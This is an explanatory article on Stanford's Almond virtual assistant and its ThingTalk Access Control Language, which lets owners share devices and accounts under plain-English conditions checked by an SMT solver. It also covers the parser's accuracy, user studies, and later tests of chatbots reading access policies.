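# Natural-language access control in Stanford's Almond virtual assistant

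## Almond and the problem of sharing accounts and devices

Almond was an open-source virtual assistant that Monica Lam, a Stanford computer science professor, and her students began building in 2015. Like Amazon's Alexa or Google Assistant, it took requests in ordinary English and carried them out on a person's online accounts and household devices. But it could run on the user's own phone or home server, and it translated each request into a small program instead of looking up a ready-made skill. In 2018, Lam and four colleagues, Giovanni Campagna, Silei Xu, Rakesh Ramesh and Michael Fischer, published an extension of the system at UbiComp, a conference on computing in everyday settings. The extension let people share their accounts and devices with others under conditions stated in plain language. In an example from Stanford HAI's *The Stanford Open Virtual Assistant Lab (OVAL)* (2019),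 a woman could tell Almond that "my father can see motion" on her security device, "but only if I am not home".

Almond never became a mass-market product. Campagna, who wrote the original version as a doctoral student, still called it a research prototype in his interview with Robino (2020), *What's Next for Stanford University Open-Source Virtual Assistant Almond*.

### Thingpedia and ThingTalk

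What Almond could do depended on Thingpedia, a public repository that any developer could add to. Each entry covered one kind of device or web service and listed its functions. To start filling the repository, Campagna, Ramesh and colleagues asked a class of 60 students to write entries (*Almond*, 2017). The students wrote 57, of which 45 worked. These gave Almond 187 functions, covering things as different as newspapers, thermostats and bathroom scales. By 2018 Thingpedia had grown to more than 60 devices and about 200 functions.

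An entry described each function for both the machine and the user. Lam prints the entry for a security camera in *Autonomy and Privacy with Open Federated Virtual Assistants*, a grant proposal from around the autumn of 2018. The camera's one function takes no input and returns the web address of a picture and two true-or-false values, one for whether a person is in view and one for whether there is motion. The entry also includes sentences that a user might say ("show me my security camera") and a fixed phrase that Almond can use to confirm what it is about to do.

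Conditional commands and permissions both depend on the list of returned values. The skill repositories of Alexa and Google, as Lam describes them, recorded what a user might ask for and the inputs required, but not the results. An assistant can use that information to pass a spoken request to a weather service, but not to remind someone to take an umbrella whenever the next day's forecast is rain, because the reminder depends on the forecast's result. Similarly, an owner can restrict a camera to moments of motion only if the system has a record that the camera reports motion.

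Almond translated commands into a formal language called ThingTalk. A command has up to three clauses: "when" gives the event that starts it, "get" retrieves data, and "do" performs an action. In *Solving the Next Billion-People Privacy Problem*, a talk at the USENIX Security conference, Lam (2018) used the example of Bob, an asthma patient who wants a record of where he uses his inhaler when he is away from home.

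| Clause | What Bob says | The same in ThingTalk | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| when | "When I use my inhaler" | `monitor @Inhaler-use()` | Almond watches the inhaler and starts the program at each new use |
| get | "get my GPS location, if it is not home" | `@GPS(), location <> "home"` | Almond reads Bob's position and goes on only if he is somewhere else |
| do | "write it to logfile in Box" | `@Box-write(file="logfile", data=location)` | Almond writes the position to a file on Box, a cloud storage service |

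The sign `@` marks a function from Thingpedia, and `<>` means "is not equal to". The group called the condition on the location a filter. Other filters test whether a number is above or below a limit, or whether a text contains, begins with or ends with a given string. Bob's word "it" becomes `data=location`, which passes the output of the GPS function to Box as an input. Commercial assistants of the time could do each of these things separately, but offered no way to chain them in one sentence.

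Most commands are shorter. A program can start "now" instead of waiting for an event, and if it has no "do" clause, Almond shows the user the result, as with "Get my latest email."

A semantic parser, a machine-learning model that turns sentences into formal programs, translated the user's English into ThingTalk. Almond could also turn a program back into English for the user to confirm. Lam's proposal relies on this second ability because English is ambiguous, while a ThingTalk program has only one meaning. Once the user has agreed to the sentence that Almond reads back, the machine has a definite program to execute.

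### Passwords and permissions

Bob's log involves only Bob, but he runs into problems if he wants to share part of it with someone else. "Sharing is broken today", Lam wrote in the proposal. Two people with accounts on the same service can share only in the ways its designers provided. Otherwise, the owner has to give away a password, which gives full access to the account. This can expose other accounts too, because many people sign in to other services with their Facebook or Google login, and anyone who has that login can get into all of them.

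Lam's slides illustrate the problem with an everyday example. A mother wants her child to follow somebody on Twitter and asks for access to the child's account. The child is willing to let her add that one person but nobody else. Sharing the password would not enforce that limit, and it would also let her post, read private messages and lock the child out.

Home devices raise the same problem. In *Understanding and Improving Security and Privacy in Multi-User Smart Homes*, Zeng and Roesner (2019) judged that much smart-home technology was poorly suited to households with several people and sometimes lacked even basic access control.

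Access control determines who may do what with a given resource in a computer system. The simplest kind that Lam discusses is role-based control, in which the decision depends only on who is asking. In a company the role might be "accountant", and in a family it is a relationship. Under a role-based rule, a parent can either let a teenage daughter use a credit card or not. Under an attribute-based rule, the decision also depends on the circumstances of each use, so the parent can let her spend up to $20, or pay only in restaurants. Attributes can include time, place, amount and content. One example in the slides limits a ten-year-old's use of Netflix to between 7 and 9 p.m., or to films rated G or PG.

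A shared password gives coarser control than either kind of rule. The daughter and the parent use the same login, so the service cannot distinguish between them or apply a rule about daughters. Revoking one person's access is also hard, because the owner has to change the password and then give the new one to everyone who still needs it.

Attribute-based rules are much closer to what people mean, but consumer services did not offer them, partly because they relied on settings menus. A developer has to foresee each option, program it and find room for it on a settings page. Lam argued that the need to keep such pages manageable confines software to the most common and most profitable uses. The owner of a camera might care about the hour, whether anybody is home, which way the camera faces or who appears in the picture. She might want any combination of these conditions, and different rules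 for her father and a neighbour. Some conditions also depend on information from other devices. Her phone can report whether she is at home, but a camera maker's settings page would need access to other companies' products to use that information.

A virtual assistant is better placed to manage sharing because it already has the owner's logins to all these services, and the owner can use a sentence to set a condition that no menu lists. The group therefore proposed sending a friend's request to the owner's assistant, which would carry it out under the owner's rules and return only the permitted result, without sharing the password.

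### From group feeds to owners' conditions

Lam had been working on sharing without a central company for some years before Almond. Her earlier group, the MobiSocial Computing Laboratory, grew out of research on mobile and social computing that began in 2008. It built a "personal cloud butler", a service that people could host at home to store their data and let friends search the parts they had access to. It also built Musubi, an encrypted messaging platform that led to a start-up and its chat app, Omlet. In 2015 the laboratory began ThingEngine, a control hub for internet-connected devices that could run on a phone, a home server or a cloud service. Access control was already "at the core" of the design, according to the project's description, and owners would be able to share data with doctors and health institutions and later revoke permission.

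Campagna told Robino that Almond began in the spring of 2015 as a class project called Sabrina. The project was modeled on IFTTT ("If This Then That"), a website where people link one service to another so that, for example, a new Facebook profile picture also appears on Twitter. IFTTT ran these links on its own servers and needed its users' credentials to do so, but the students wanted a distributed version. The public code repository for ThingTalk dates from 31 January 2016, according to the *stanford-oval/thingtalk* page on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software.

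The first design for sharing was quite unlike the later one. Campagna, Seo and colleagues based it on group chat in *ThingTalk*, a preprint that was online by March 2016. A "feed" was a channel with a fixed set of members, and a ThingTalk app could run on the devices of everyone in it. Their location-sharing app needed only two rules. The first put each new GPS reading from a member in a slot labelled "Location", which the whole feed could see. The second plotted a member's Location on a map on every other member's device whenever it changed. In a four-rule app for people at a conference, each participant's device published its owner's name and employer from LinkedIn and alerted the owner to colleagues in the group. Data travelled between members' own systems through Omlet, and each member's logins stayed on that member's system.

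In this design, a member gave permission by accepting an app's invitation in the chat, which gave everybody in the feed access to whatever the app used. Apps could contain conditions. For example, an app for races between friends published a runner's time of arrival only when the runner had come within 50 metres of the finish. But the app's programmer had chosen that condition, and Campagna and colleagues expected technically skilled people to write apps for everyone else to download. A member who wanted to share her location with her father on weekdays and with her friends at weekends would have needed two feeds and somebody to program them.

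By April 2017, when the group presented Almond under that name at the World Wide Web conference in Perth, Australia, its description of the language no longer included the feeds. The Perth paper is mostly about one person and that person's devices. Its contribution to the later work on sharing was to keep credentials on a phone or home server, in a component called ThingSystem, which also stored the user's data and ran the ThingTalk programs. To connect Twitter, for example, ThingSystem looked up the Thingpedia entry, downloaded the code, sent the user to Twitter's own login page and saved the resulting access token. Any command could then use the account without another login. The one gap in privacy was that the text of each command went to a web service, though an anonymous one, because the translator needed more memory than a phone could spare.

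In this version of Almond, other people mainly received data that a user chose to send them. In one of the paper's scenarios, a man who has pointed a camera at a hummingbird feeder asks Almond to send his wife the video whenever there is motion, but she has no way to request it from his assistant herself.

Natural language was also still a weak point. Campagna and colleagues gave 13 computer science students everyday scenarios and had them type their own commands. Almond translated 40% of the inputs completely. For another 27%, it found the right function but got the parameters wrong. Another 24% asked for things it could not do, and the remaining 9% failed because the user had left out quotation marks. The students preferred typing to scrolling through menus for low-stakes commands, such as reminders. But they sometimes found the confirmation sentences confusing, and they preferred the menu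 for posting to social media or programming a security camera or a lock. The sample was small and unusually technical, but the result was still awkward for anyone planning to put permissions into plain English, because cameras and locks are the kinds of devices people would be granting permission to use.

In 2017, ThingTalk had separate functions for detecting an event and for looking something up, so "when there is a new tweet" and "get the latest tweets" used different functions. Lam reports that the overlap between the two kinds made an accurate parser impossible. The group then merged them, and the word `monitor`, as in Bob's program, now turned any lookup into an event.

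The design in the 2018 paper kept the logins on the owner's side, as the Perth design had, and again let people share with one another, as the feeds had, but now the owner set the terms. She could give her father one permission and a neighbour another, and attach conditions to each. Almond recorded these permissions and conditions in the ThingTalk Access Control Language (TACL), an extension of ThingTalk.

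All this happened before Almond's later home, the Open Virtual Assistant Lab (OVAL), opened. In June 2019 the Computing Community Consortium (2019) reported a new grant from the US National Science Foundation to extend the assistant's capabilities and privacy protection, with Stanford specialists in security, language processing and human-computer interaction joining Lam. Lam and Alex Varanese announced the lab's founding on 3 September 2019 on the website of Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI.

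## How a request is made, restricted and checked

Lam presented the design with the example of a father and his daughter, Alice, who each have their own Almond. The father tells his assistant, "Ask @alice to notify me when her security camera detects motion."

### From Dad's request to Alice's policy

Dad's assistant translates his sentence into a ThingTalk program and sends it to Alice's assistant:

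`σ = SELF, ε = @alice : monitor @security_camera.event(), has_motion = true ⇒ return`

The part before the colon is new. Sigma (σ) stands for the person making the request and epsilon (ε) for the person whose assistant will carry it out. The rest is ordinary ThingTalk, except that the program ends in `return` because the person who wants the result is somewhere else.

The two assistants communicate through the Distributed ThingTalk Protocol (DTP), which the group designed to run programs across several people's assistants. DTP splits Dad's request into two programs. One runs on Alice's side, watches the camera and sends back matching events. The other runs on Dad's side and shows him those events.

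Before running a request, Alice's assistant checks the policies she has already set. If they cover the request, the assistant runs it and tells her. In the example they do not, so the assistant translates Dad's program back into English and asks for her permission. The question is clumsily worded, saying that Dad wants to hear of any event on her camera where "has motion is equal to true".

The wording is awkward because Almond assembles such questions from the fixed phrases in Thingpedia. Lam concedes in the grant proposal that this makes the assistant sound unnatural, but the fixed phrases also let the group reason about whether a question correctly describes the program behind it. Accuracy matters here because Alice is about to let somebody else's code run on her accounts. A neural network could produce a smoother question, but it might occasionally describe a program other than the one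 that would run.

Alice replies, "Only if I'm not home." Her assistant adds this condition to Dad's program, saves the result as a policy and starts watching the camera. When the camera detects motion while she is out, her assistant sends the event to Dad's assistant, which notifies him.

If the assistant had offered only "allow" and "deny", Alice would have had to either let Dad keep track of her evenings at home or refuse him altogether. She could also have set the policy in advance, but Lam argues that owners find it hard to predict what other people will ask for. Once the policy exists, Dad can make the same request again without the assistant having to ask Alice.

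### Reading the policy

The policy that Alice's assistant saves is written in TACL and looks much like the program that Dad's assistant sent. Its parts, in order, are:

| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `σ = @dad` | The request has to come from Dad |
| `ε = SELF` | Alice's own assistant runs the program |
| `monitor @security_camera.event()` | The program may watch for new events on the camera |
| `has_motion = true` | The camera must have detected motion |
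| `&&` | "And": the conditions on both sides must hold |
| `@phone.get_gps() {location ≠ home}` | Alice's phone must be somewhere other than her home |
| `⇒ return` | The event may go back to Dad's assistant |

`SELF` has changed sides. In Dad's program it meant Dad, and in Alice's policy it means Alice.

Alice's assistant checks the condition about the phone by calling a second function to read her position. It tests the result without sending it to Dad's assistant.

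Every TACL policy consists of a condition on the requester, followed by a ThingTalk program with a filter on each clause. An ordinary command can filter only its "when" and "get" clauses, but a policy can also filter the "do" clause to restrict an action's inputs, such as the account to follow on Twitter. The condition on the requester can name one person or a group, and can combine tests with "and", "or" and "not".

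Parts of a policy can be wildcards. The policy then allows every program that has actual values in place of the wildcards and meets the conditions, so the owner does not need a separate policy for each possible request.

Most everyday permissions are simpler than Alice's. Campagna, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Genie*, a paper on building semantic parsers, give the example "my secretary is allowed to see my work emails":

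`σ = "secretary" : now ⇒ @com.gmail.inbox filter labels contains "work" ⇒ notify`

This policy allows a single lookup, and the first parser the group reported for TACL could translate only policies with one lookup or one action. Alice's reply is probably easier to parse than her complete policy would be, because her assistant already has Dad's request in formal form and has to translate only the condition she adds.

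### Permissions without prohibitions

A TACL policy can allow a program but never forbid one. If no policy covers a request, the assistant has to ask the owner. Lam chose this design so that people could add policies without creating contradictions. In a language with both permissions and prohibitions, one policy may allow what another forbids, so the system needs a further rule to decide which one applies. TACL needs no such rule, and the order of the policies doesn't matter.

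The "only" in Alice's reply does not cancel permissions she has already given. Suppose she had told Almond a year earlier that everyone in her family could watch the camera at any time. Her new policy lets Dad watch while she is out, but the old one still lets him watch while she is at home. To prevent that, she would have to remember the old policy, find it and change it. She could change it to "family except Dad", since the condition on the requester can contain "not". Lam's proposal lists interactions between rules, corner cases and unintended consequences among the problems that the group still had to study.

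TACL also differs from XACML (eXtensible Access Control Markup Language), an established language for attribute-based policies, in what each policy controls. XACML deals with single requests, while a TACL policy covers a whole program, including the movement of data from one service to another. Lam illustrates this with a laboratory that lets its students post articles from the ACM, a computing society, to the laboratory's Facebook account, provided that the articles have the tag "access control":

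`group(σ, @students), ε = self : now ⇒ @acm.search, contains(tags, "access control") ⇒ @facebook.post, url = acm.url`

In the TACL policy, `url = acm.url` requires the address a student posts to the Facebook account to be one that the search of the ACM's articles returned. If a system checked each step separately, a student allowed both to search and to post could search for a suitable article and then post something else.

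Two other languages, Polymer and Resin, also set policies for programs, but software developers write those policies, often for their own code, to enforce general requirements such as data integrity. An ordinary user writes a TACL policy to let somebody else's program do one limited thing, so its meaning has to be clear to a person who knows nothing about the code.

### Checking a request against a policy

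To apply a policy, Almond has to determine whether a program stays within it. Comparing the two texts is not enough, because a policy that allows payments up to $20 should also cover a request to pay $15. Almond therefore translates both the program and the policy into logical formulas and gives them to an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, which determines whether any combination of numbers, strings and other typed values would make a formula true.

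Lam shows the formula for a policy that lets a friend copy pictures of cats from the owner's Instagram to the owner's Twitter account. It consists of five statements joined by "and":

- The requester is `@bob`.
- The picture's address and hashtags are values that Instagram returned.
- The hashtags include #cat.
- The address that goes to Twitter is the address that came from Instagram.
- The caption is "cat".

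The address and the hashtags are unknowns in the formula, so it describes every post that the policy allows rather than one particular picture.

If `p` is a program and `c` is a policy, Lam writes their formulas as `L[p]` and `L[c]`. The program conforms to the policy when the solver can show that nothing satisfies

`L[p] ∧ ¬L[c]`

where `∧` means "and" and `¬` means "not". In other words, the solver looks for a situation in which the program would do something that the policy does not allow. If it proves that no such situation exists, the program conforms.

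Dad's original program fails this test, even against the policy that Alice made in response to it. His formula requires that Dad is the requester, that the camera has detected motion and that the event goes back to him. Alice's formula also requires that her phone is away from home. The solver can therefore find a counterexample in which the camera detects motion while Alice is at home, because Dad's program would report this motion and her policy does not allow that.

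The assistant can still give Dad part of what he asked for. It forms a new program, `p′ = p ∧ c`, which does what Dad requested whenever the policy permits it. Here, `p′` is Dad's program with the condition on Alice's location added. This program must conform to the policy, because a counterexample would have to satisfy both `L[c]` and `¬L[c]`.

Lam calls `p′` the least restrictive conforming program because no permitted version of Dad's program can return an event that `p′` leaves out. A permitted version returns only events that Dad asked for and Alice allows. Every such event satisfies both `L[p]` and `L[c]`, so `p′` returns it too.

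One of Lam's policies lets Dr. Smith follow a patient's peak-flow meter, which measures how fast a person can breathe out, when the reading drops below 180 litres a minute. If the doctor asks for alerts below 150, the program conforms and runs unchanged, because every reading below 150 is also below 180. If he asks for alerts below 200, a reading of 190 would meet the request but not the policy, so the assistant narrows the program to readings below 180. If he asks for readings above 250, no reading can satisfy both the request and the policy. Lam calls this conjunction "null", and the doctor would need a new permission from the patient.

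This kind of check would be much harder in a general programming language. Even for SQL, the standard database query language, Campagna and colleagues note that no algorithm can determine in every case whether two queries are equivalent. ThingTalk has only one construct and no user-written loops, so it is practical to describe a whole program in a formula. The open-source ThingTalk library from Stanford's Open Virtual Assistant Lab includes an interface for analysing programs with an SMT solver.

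### Before the program runs and while it runs

When a request arrives, the solver works on the formulas and does not need Alice's location. It can check anything that does not depend on a device's readings, such as who is asking, which functions the program uses and whether a limit of 150 falls within a limit of 180.

Alice's location is different because it changes during the day. A check when Dad makes his request would show only whether she was at home then, but his program might watch the camera for months. Her assistant therefore makes her location a condition of the program and tests it as events occur. Dad's alerts stop when she comes home and can resume when she leaves, without Alice deciding again or the solver running again.

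This arrangement also makes the solver's speed less critical, because the solver does not have to run for every camera event. Lam reports that the SMT solver CVC4 (version 1.5) took 0.4 seconds to check 50 policies that all allowed the same functions. Few people would write that many policies for one camera, and a delay of less than half a second would be hard to notice when Dad may have to wait for Alice to reply.

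Lam's group ran the test on a 2.5 GHz Intel Xeon processor with 80 GB of memory, far more than a phone has. The result suggests that the method is fast enough for a server, but it does not show how long the same check would take on the phones and small home servers that Almond was also supposed to run on.

### What the proof guarantees

The group also gave ThingTalk a denotational semantics, a precise mathematical account of what each program means. According to Lam, the group used this account to prove that SMT formulas can express and enforce conformance. Therefore, if the solver and the rest of the software work correctly, a program that passes the check, or that the assistant has narrowed to fit, will do nothing that the formal policy excludes.

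The proof starts from the formal policy, so it cannot show that the policy is what Alice meant. If the parser mistook "not home" for "home", Almond would reliably enforce the wrong rule. To catch such a mistake, Alice has to read and understand the English version of the policy.

She could also approve a correct translation and still be surprised by its effects. Her policy restricts which events Dad receives, but not which details of each event. Each camera event includes the address of a picture, so letting Dad hear about motion appears to let him see the picture too, although her assistant's question did not mention one.

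The guarantee also depends on the devices, because Almond treats the location of Alice's phone as Alice's location. If she leaves the phone at the office, her assistant will treat her as out and send Dad alerts about her own movements at home, even though the program conforms to the policy.

After an event reaches Dad, Almond no longer controls it. He can keep the picture, forward it or post it online. Alice can withdraw the policy to prevent further alerts, but she cannot take back the ones he already has.

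Dad can also learn from the alerts when Alice is out, which she never agreed to share. The policy was supposed to use her location privately, and her assistant never sends Dad her GPS position. But it sends alerts only when her phone is away from home, so if Dad knows about this condition, he can infer from each alert that she is out. This inference is a deduction from the policy, not a finding reported by Lam. The formal check cannot prevent it, because conformance requires every alert to meet the location condition.

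If the condition were hidden from Dad, he might assume after a quiet evening that nothing had moved near the camera, when in fact Alice was at home and her assistant had withheld the alerts. Lam's example does not include a message informing him of the restriction.

How much a condition reveals depends on what the requester already knows. If Alice allowed alerts only between nine and five, an alert would reveal nothing new about the time, which Dad already knows. But an alert sent only when she is out also reveals that she is out, which he could not otherwise learn from the camera. Alice may not mind her father knowing this, but she might not want a neighbour or a former partner to know.

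## How well it understood policies, and whether people wanted them

The formal check takes the policy as given, so Alice's father gets the right alerts only if the semantic parser has translated "Only if I'm not home" correctly.

A neural parser learns from thousands of sentences, each paired with its correct translation. For commercial assistants, experts wrote the translations by hand. Lam's group could not afford experts, and it had no existing sentences to use because hardly anyone had given a virtual assistant a conditional permission.

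### Training the parser without users

The researchers generated their own sentences. Software can produce any number of valid ThingTalk programs, but the hard part is finding English for them. The researchers wrote templates that pair a piece of code with a phrase, such as "when I modify a file in Dropbox" or "send a Slack message", and other templates that join the pieces in different orders. The software can then write "send a Slack message when I modify a file in Dropbox" or "when I modify a file in Dropbox, send a Slack message", with the correct program already attached.

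Generated sentences are often stiff. Campagna and colleagues give the example "my Dropbox files having modified time after a week ago". They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to reword a sample. Each reworded sentence kept the original's program, so the workers never saw any code. The workers' wording also gave the researchers ideas for new templates, which they used to generate more sentences.

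The first attempt to have workers reword commands failed. Lam reports that the workers did not understand commands that wait for an event, and sent back sentences that were wrong or barely changed. For the 2019 toolkit, Genie, the group showed each sentence to several workers and asked each for two rewordings, because people made only the most obvious change when asked for one and struggled to come up with three. Software then removed obvious mistakes, and other workers checked the rest.

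Genie also trained the parser on the stiff, generated sentences, which earlier researchers had used only as a source for rewordings. These sentences cover many combinations of functions that no worker reworded. On one realistic test of ordinary commands, a parser trained on both generated sentences and rewordings got 62% right, compared with 53% for generated sentences alone and 46% for rewordings alone.

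Six templates for joining the pieces of an access policy generated 432,511 sentences. The group already had a few thousand reworded policies from its 2018 work. According to Lam's slides, it had also collected 3,577 commands like Dad's, which ask for something from another person's assistant.

### From 74% to 96%, and then 82%

The first parser for TACL translated 74% of policies correctly. Its training and test sets together contained 4,742 reworded policies. Each policy allowed only one lookup or one action, and the user had to put quotation marks around every name or piece of text. Campagna and colleagues considered this parser impractical for voice commands because users can't speak quotation marks.

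With Genie, the researchers removed the quotation marks from the same data and trained a new parser. It correctly translated 96% of 702 held-out policies and 82% of 132 policies that people had written more freely. In both tests, a translation counted as correct only if it got every function, parameter and filter right.

Workers made the 702 policies in one test set by rewording sentences that a computer had generated from templates, as they did for much of the training data. A worker who sees "my secretary is allowed to see my work emails" may change a few words, but the sentence keeps the template's structure and mentions nothing new. For the 132 policies in the other set, workers looked at a "cheatsheet" of phrases for 15 randomly chosen services, then wrote their own policies after the researchers took it away.

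Testing a parser on rewordings can overstate how well it handles realistic commands. In an earlier experiment with ordinary commands, a parser trained on rewordings for the original version of ThingTalk scored 95% when the test used the same programs as the training data. It scored 48% on rewordings that combined functions in new ways and about 40% on realistic commands.

The 82% figure is therefore the better guide to how well Almond would have understood its users, but the sample of 132 sentences is so small that chance alone could move the result by six or seven percentage points in either direction. Policies were still easier than ordinary commands, on which the Genie parser reached only 62% in a similar test. Campagna and colleagues attribute the difference to the limited number of simple policies that make sense.

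The Genie tests did not include compound policies, only ones that allowed someone to look something up or perform an action immediately. That leaves out policies such as Alice's, which lets her father monitor a camera over time, and the laboratory's, which lets students search for ACM articles and post them to Facebook. TACL could express both, but the 82% figure does not measure how often the parser would have understood either one.

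### Reading the policy back

At 82% accuracy, the parser mistranslates nearly one policy in five. Almond is unlikely to detect these errors, because most wrong translations are valid programs. In Genie's validation test on ordinary commands, 96% of the parser's outputs were well-formed programs, but only 68% were correct. In more than a quarter of cases, then, Almond would have had a program it could run that did something other than what the user had asked.

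The owner has to confirm an English version of the policy, but this safeguard works only if she reads it carefully. The accuracy tests did not measure how many errors owners would catch. If they caught nine out of ten, about two policies in every hundred would still be wrong. The wording makes careful reading harder. Students in the 2017 trial had already found some of Almond's confirmation sentences confusing, and a policy with several conditions produces a longer sentence than a reminder does.

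The accuracy figures also count all errors equally, though some do more harm than others. If the parser confuses Dropbox with Google Drive, the policy will probably be useless to the person it was meant for, who will complain. But if the parser drops "if I am not home" from Alice's policy, the policy still works well for her father, so she may never find out that it shares more than she intended.

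Lam's slides list a graphical interface and training on a person's own commands as two other remedies for an inaccurate parser. The prototype could automatically generate screens for each step of a request, from Dad's question to the restriction and approval by Ann, who plays Alice's part in these screens. An owner who did not trust the parser could use the screens instead.

### Would conditions make people share more?

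The group also tested whether people had any use for such policies. In a survey of 200 people, it asked whether they would be comfortable giving somebody a permission outright and whether they would be comfortable giving it with a condition attached. The slides show these examples:

| Permission | One condition | Another condition |
|---|---|---|
| A teenage daughter uses a credit card | A budget of $20 | Restaurants only |
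| An Amazon courier unlocks the door | The package is worth over $1,000 | The security camera is on |
| Friends open a cloud drive | Photos with their faces in them | Photos in one folder |
| A parent or child sees the security cameras | The owner is not at home | Cameras facing the front yard or garage |
| A ten-year-old uses Netflix | Between 7 and 9 p.m. | Free films rated G or PG |

Lam summarises the result as a doubling of people's willingness to share. This supports the idea that many owners refuse because the only permission on offer is too broad. But parents would presumably be more comfortable lending a credit card with a $20 limit, so the size of the effect matters more than its direction. A doubling could be a rise from 10% to 20% or from 45% to 90%, which would have very different implications for a product.

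The researchers also supplied the conditions, so a respondent only had to recognise that "if the security camera is on" was a sensible rule for couriers. An Almond user would have to think of the rule, phrase it so the parser understood, and check the result. The survey measured what people said they would allow, and agreeing in a survey is easier than giving someone access to a real front door.

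Some of the conditions in the table would also need new software, because TACL can test only what a function in Thingpedia returns. For example, to share photos based on the faces in them, Almond would need a photo service that identifies who appears in each picture.

### What people wanted to share

In the second experiment, the group showed 60 Mechanical Turk workers three examples of conditional sharing, without describing ThingTalk or TACL, and asked them to propose policies of their own. The workers made 220 suggestions, involving 85 different things to share. Personal data accounted for 34% of the suggestions, household and other connected devices for 27%, online services for 21%, social media for 16% and business accounts for about 1%.

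The researchers then judged whether Almond could enforce each suggestion:

| Result | Share of suggestions |
|---|---|
| TACL could express it, using functions already available | 70% |
| TACL could express it, but somebody would have to add a function | 15% |
| Outside TACL's scope | 9% |
| Unenforceable | 6% |

The first two rows give the 85% that the lab usually quotes, including in Campagna's 2021 doctoral thesis. The 2018 paper also gives a figure of about 90%, which excludes the unenforceable suggestions. If no software could enforce 6% of the suggestions, TACL covered 85 of the remaining 94 in every hundred, or about 90%.

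Lam's example of an unenforceable condition is an owner who agrees to lend a friend a library card "only if you return the book on time". The assistant has to decide before the book is due, so it cannot make the loan depend on when the book comes back. It could send the friend reminders or refuse the next request if the book was late. By contrast, the child who lets her mother add one person to her Twitter account sets a condition on the request itself. The assistant can check whether the account the mother wants to follow is the one the child approved.

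Many agreements resemble the library card. A friend may borrow a car if she fills the tank afterwards, and a colleague may see a draft if he does not pass it on. An owner can still say yes, but must trust the borrower to meet the condition because the software does not enforce it.

At the time, Almond had the necessary functions for 70% of the suggestions, but its parser would not necessarily have translated them correctly. If the Genie parser had handled these suggestions with its 82% accuracy, about 57% of all the suggestions would have worked at the first attempt. This rough estimate is too high if many of the suggestions required compound policies.

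### What people thought of the prototype

Of the three experiments, only the third was about Almond itself. Under the heading "Sharing Without Passwords", the group asked 20 people to rate the concept and the app from one to five, and to say whether they would use the app. According to the 2018 paper, 18 liked the concept and 14 liked the prototype.

With so few people, the gap of four is only weak evidence that the idea was more attractive than the software. Participants in such studies also tend to be kind to the researchers who built the system. A rating cannot show whether people would still answer permission requests after three months or remember which policies they had set.

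Independent studies give firmer evidence that people need such policies. In *Access control for home data sharing*, Mazurek, Arsenault and colleagues (2010) interviewed 33 people in 15 households about how they controlled access to their digital files. Participants had invented their own methods, which did not always work, and they wanted complex policies that depended on several factors at once. The researchers also found that rules set in advance were often insufficient. This fits Almond's practice of asking the owner when a request arrives, although the interviews took place years before most homes had a voice assistant.

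People also share devices beyond the household, as Alice does with her father. Tabassum, Kropczynski and colleagues surveyed 163 owners of smart home devices for *Smart Home Beyond the Home* and found that nearly half shared a device with somebody who lived elsewhere. In a survey of 90 people for *Who's Listening*, a study of shared voice assistants, respondents were more willing to share data such as voice recordings with partners and children than with neighbours. But they did not want anyone else, even people close to them, to control certain privacy settings.

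These findings suggest that a system that considers only the relationship is too crude, which was Lam's argument for attribute-based rules. They do not show that people would choose to write such rules in sentences. Someone who trusts her family may prefer to give them full access and complain if they abuse it, because answering an assistant's questions also takes effort.

### Language models as policy readers

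Large language models can read a policy in ordinary English without templates or paid rewordings. In *I Apologize For Not Understanding Your Policy*, Mondragon, Rubio-Medrano and colleagues (2025) tested how well the public assistants ChatGPT, Google Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and Deepseek did this. They gave each one a short set of rules for a smart home, a car or a medical records system and asked it questions such as "Can Visitors manipulate the Lock?" Then they changed the rules and asked again.

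The researchers wrote each set of rules in plain English and in two more structured forms, and tested each with and without a preliminary conversation about access control. Across these variations, ChatGPT answered between 92% and 97% of the questions correctly, Gemini between 72% and 95%, and Copilot and Deepseek between 85% and 97%. Using plain English did not greatly reduce accuracy. Scores varied most with the most code-like version of the rules, falling as low as 67%.

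One recurring error involved things the rules did not mention. The smart home policy covered a lock, a television and lights, and ended with "Everything else is denied." When the researchers asked whether the homeowner could use a meter, some assistants said yes, and Gemini sometimes replied that it could not tell. The same mistake could let someone open a safe or medicine cabinet that the owner had not thought to list.

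Almond would not make this mistake, because its parser only translates the policy and does not decide on requests. Once the policy is in TACL, a request for the meter matches no rule, and the assistant has to ask the owner. The chatbots in Mondragon's study had to interpret the rules again for every question, so they could make a new error each time.

All four assistants scored lowest on the car. Mondragon and colleagues suggest that the models had been trained on less text about access control in cars than in hospitals. The rules may also have contributed. The structured versions for the car listed what people could not do and allowed everything else, whereas the home and hospital versions listed what people could do and denied the rest.

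These scores are not directly comparable with Genie's 82%, because guessing gets about half of yes-or-no questions right but almost never produces a complete formal policy. Mondragon and colleagues also used only role-based rules, without conditions on time, place or content, so they never tested their chatbots on a sentence like Alice's. They named attribute-based rules as future work. They ran their tests in September 2024 and March 2025, on models that OpenAI and Google have since replaced.

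Other researchers have combined a language model with formal enforcement, as Almond combined its parser with a solver. *Say What You Mean* (2025) describes LACE, a system for connected devices that uses a language model to turn an owner's sentences into policies and formal verification to check them. *Transparent Barriers*, by Taninaka, Jain and colleagues (2025), evaluates a prototype for a newer setting, headsets, where people use plain language to control what apps may do with the everyday objects around them.

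A more capable model should misread fewer sentences, but it still needs information about what the owner wants. *Not My Agent, Not My Boundary* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studies how to find out what a particular person would let an AI system share on their behalf, because general privacy norms do not capture individual differences. Almond relied on owners to think of the conditions themselves.

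## Federated assistants and the lab's privacy argument

Conditional sharing, as in the example of Alice's camera, was a small part of a larger plan to keep one or two companies from controlling everybody's virtual assistant. Lam argues that assistants see almost all of their users' data and stand between users and the companies they deal with. If only one or two companies offer assistants, users have to accept those companies' terms. A private alternative would give them a choice, but most people prefer convenience to privacy, so it also has to be more useful, which conditional sharing was supposed to help achieve.

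### What an assistant's owner could do

Lam's slides describe the virtual assistant as Amazon, Facebook and Google combined. A shop has records of a person's purchases and a search engine has records of her searches, but an assistant with the logins to her bank, clinic and thermostat has access to data from all three. It can also determine which company gets her business. In his interview with Robino, Campagna asked why the provider of such an assistant would not read a customer's banking data to sell her a mortgage, or check which devices she owned to promote compatible ones. He was describing an incentive, and did not accuse Amazon or Google of doing either.

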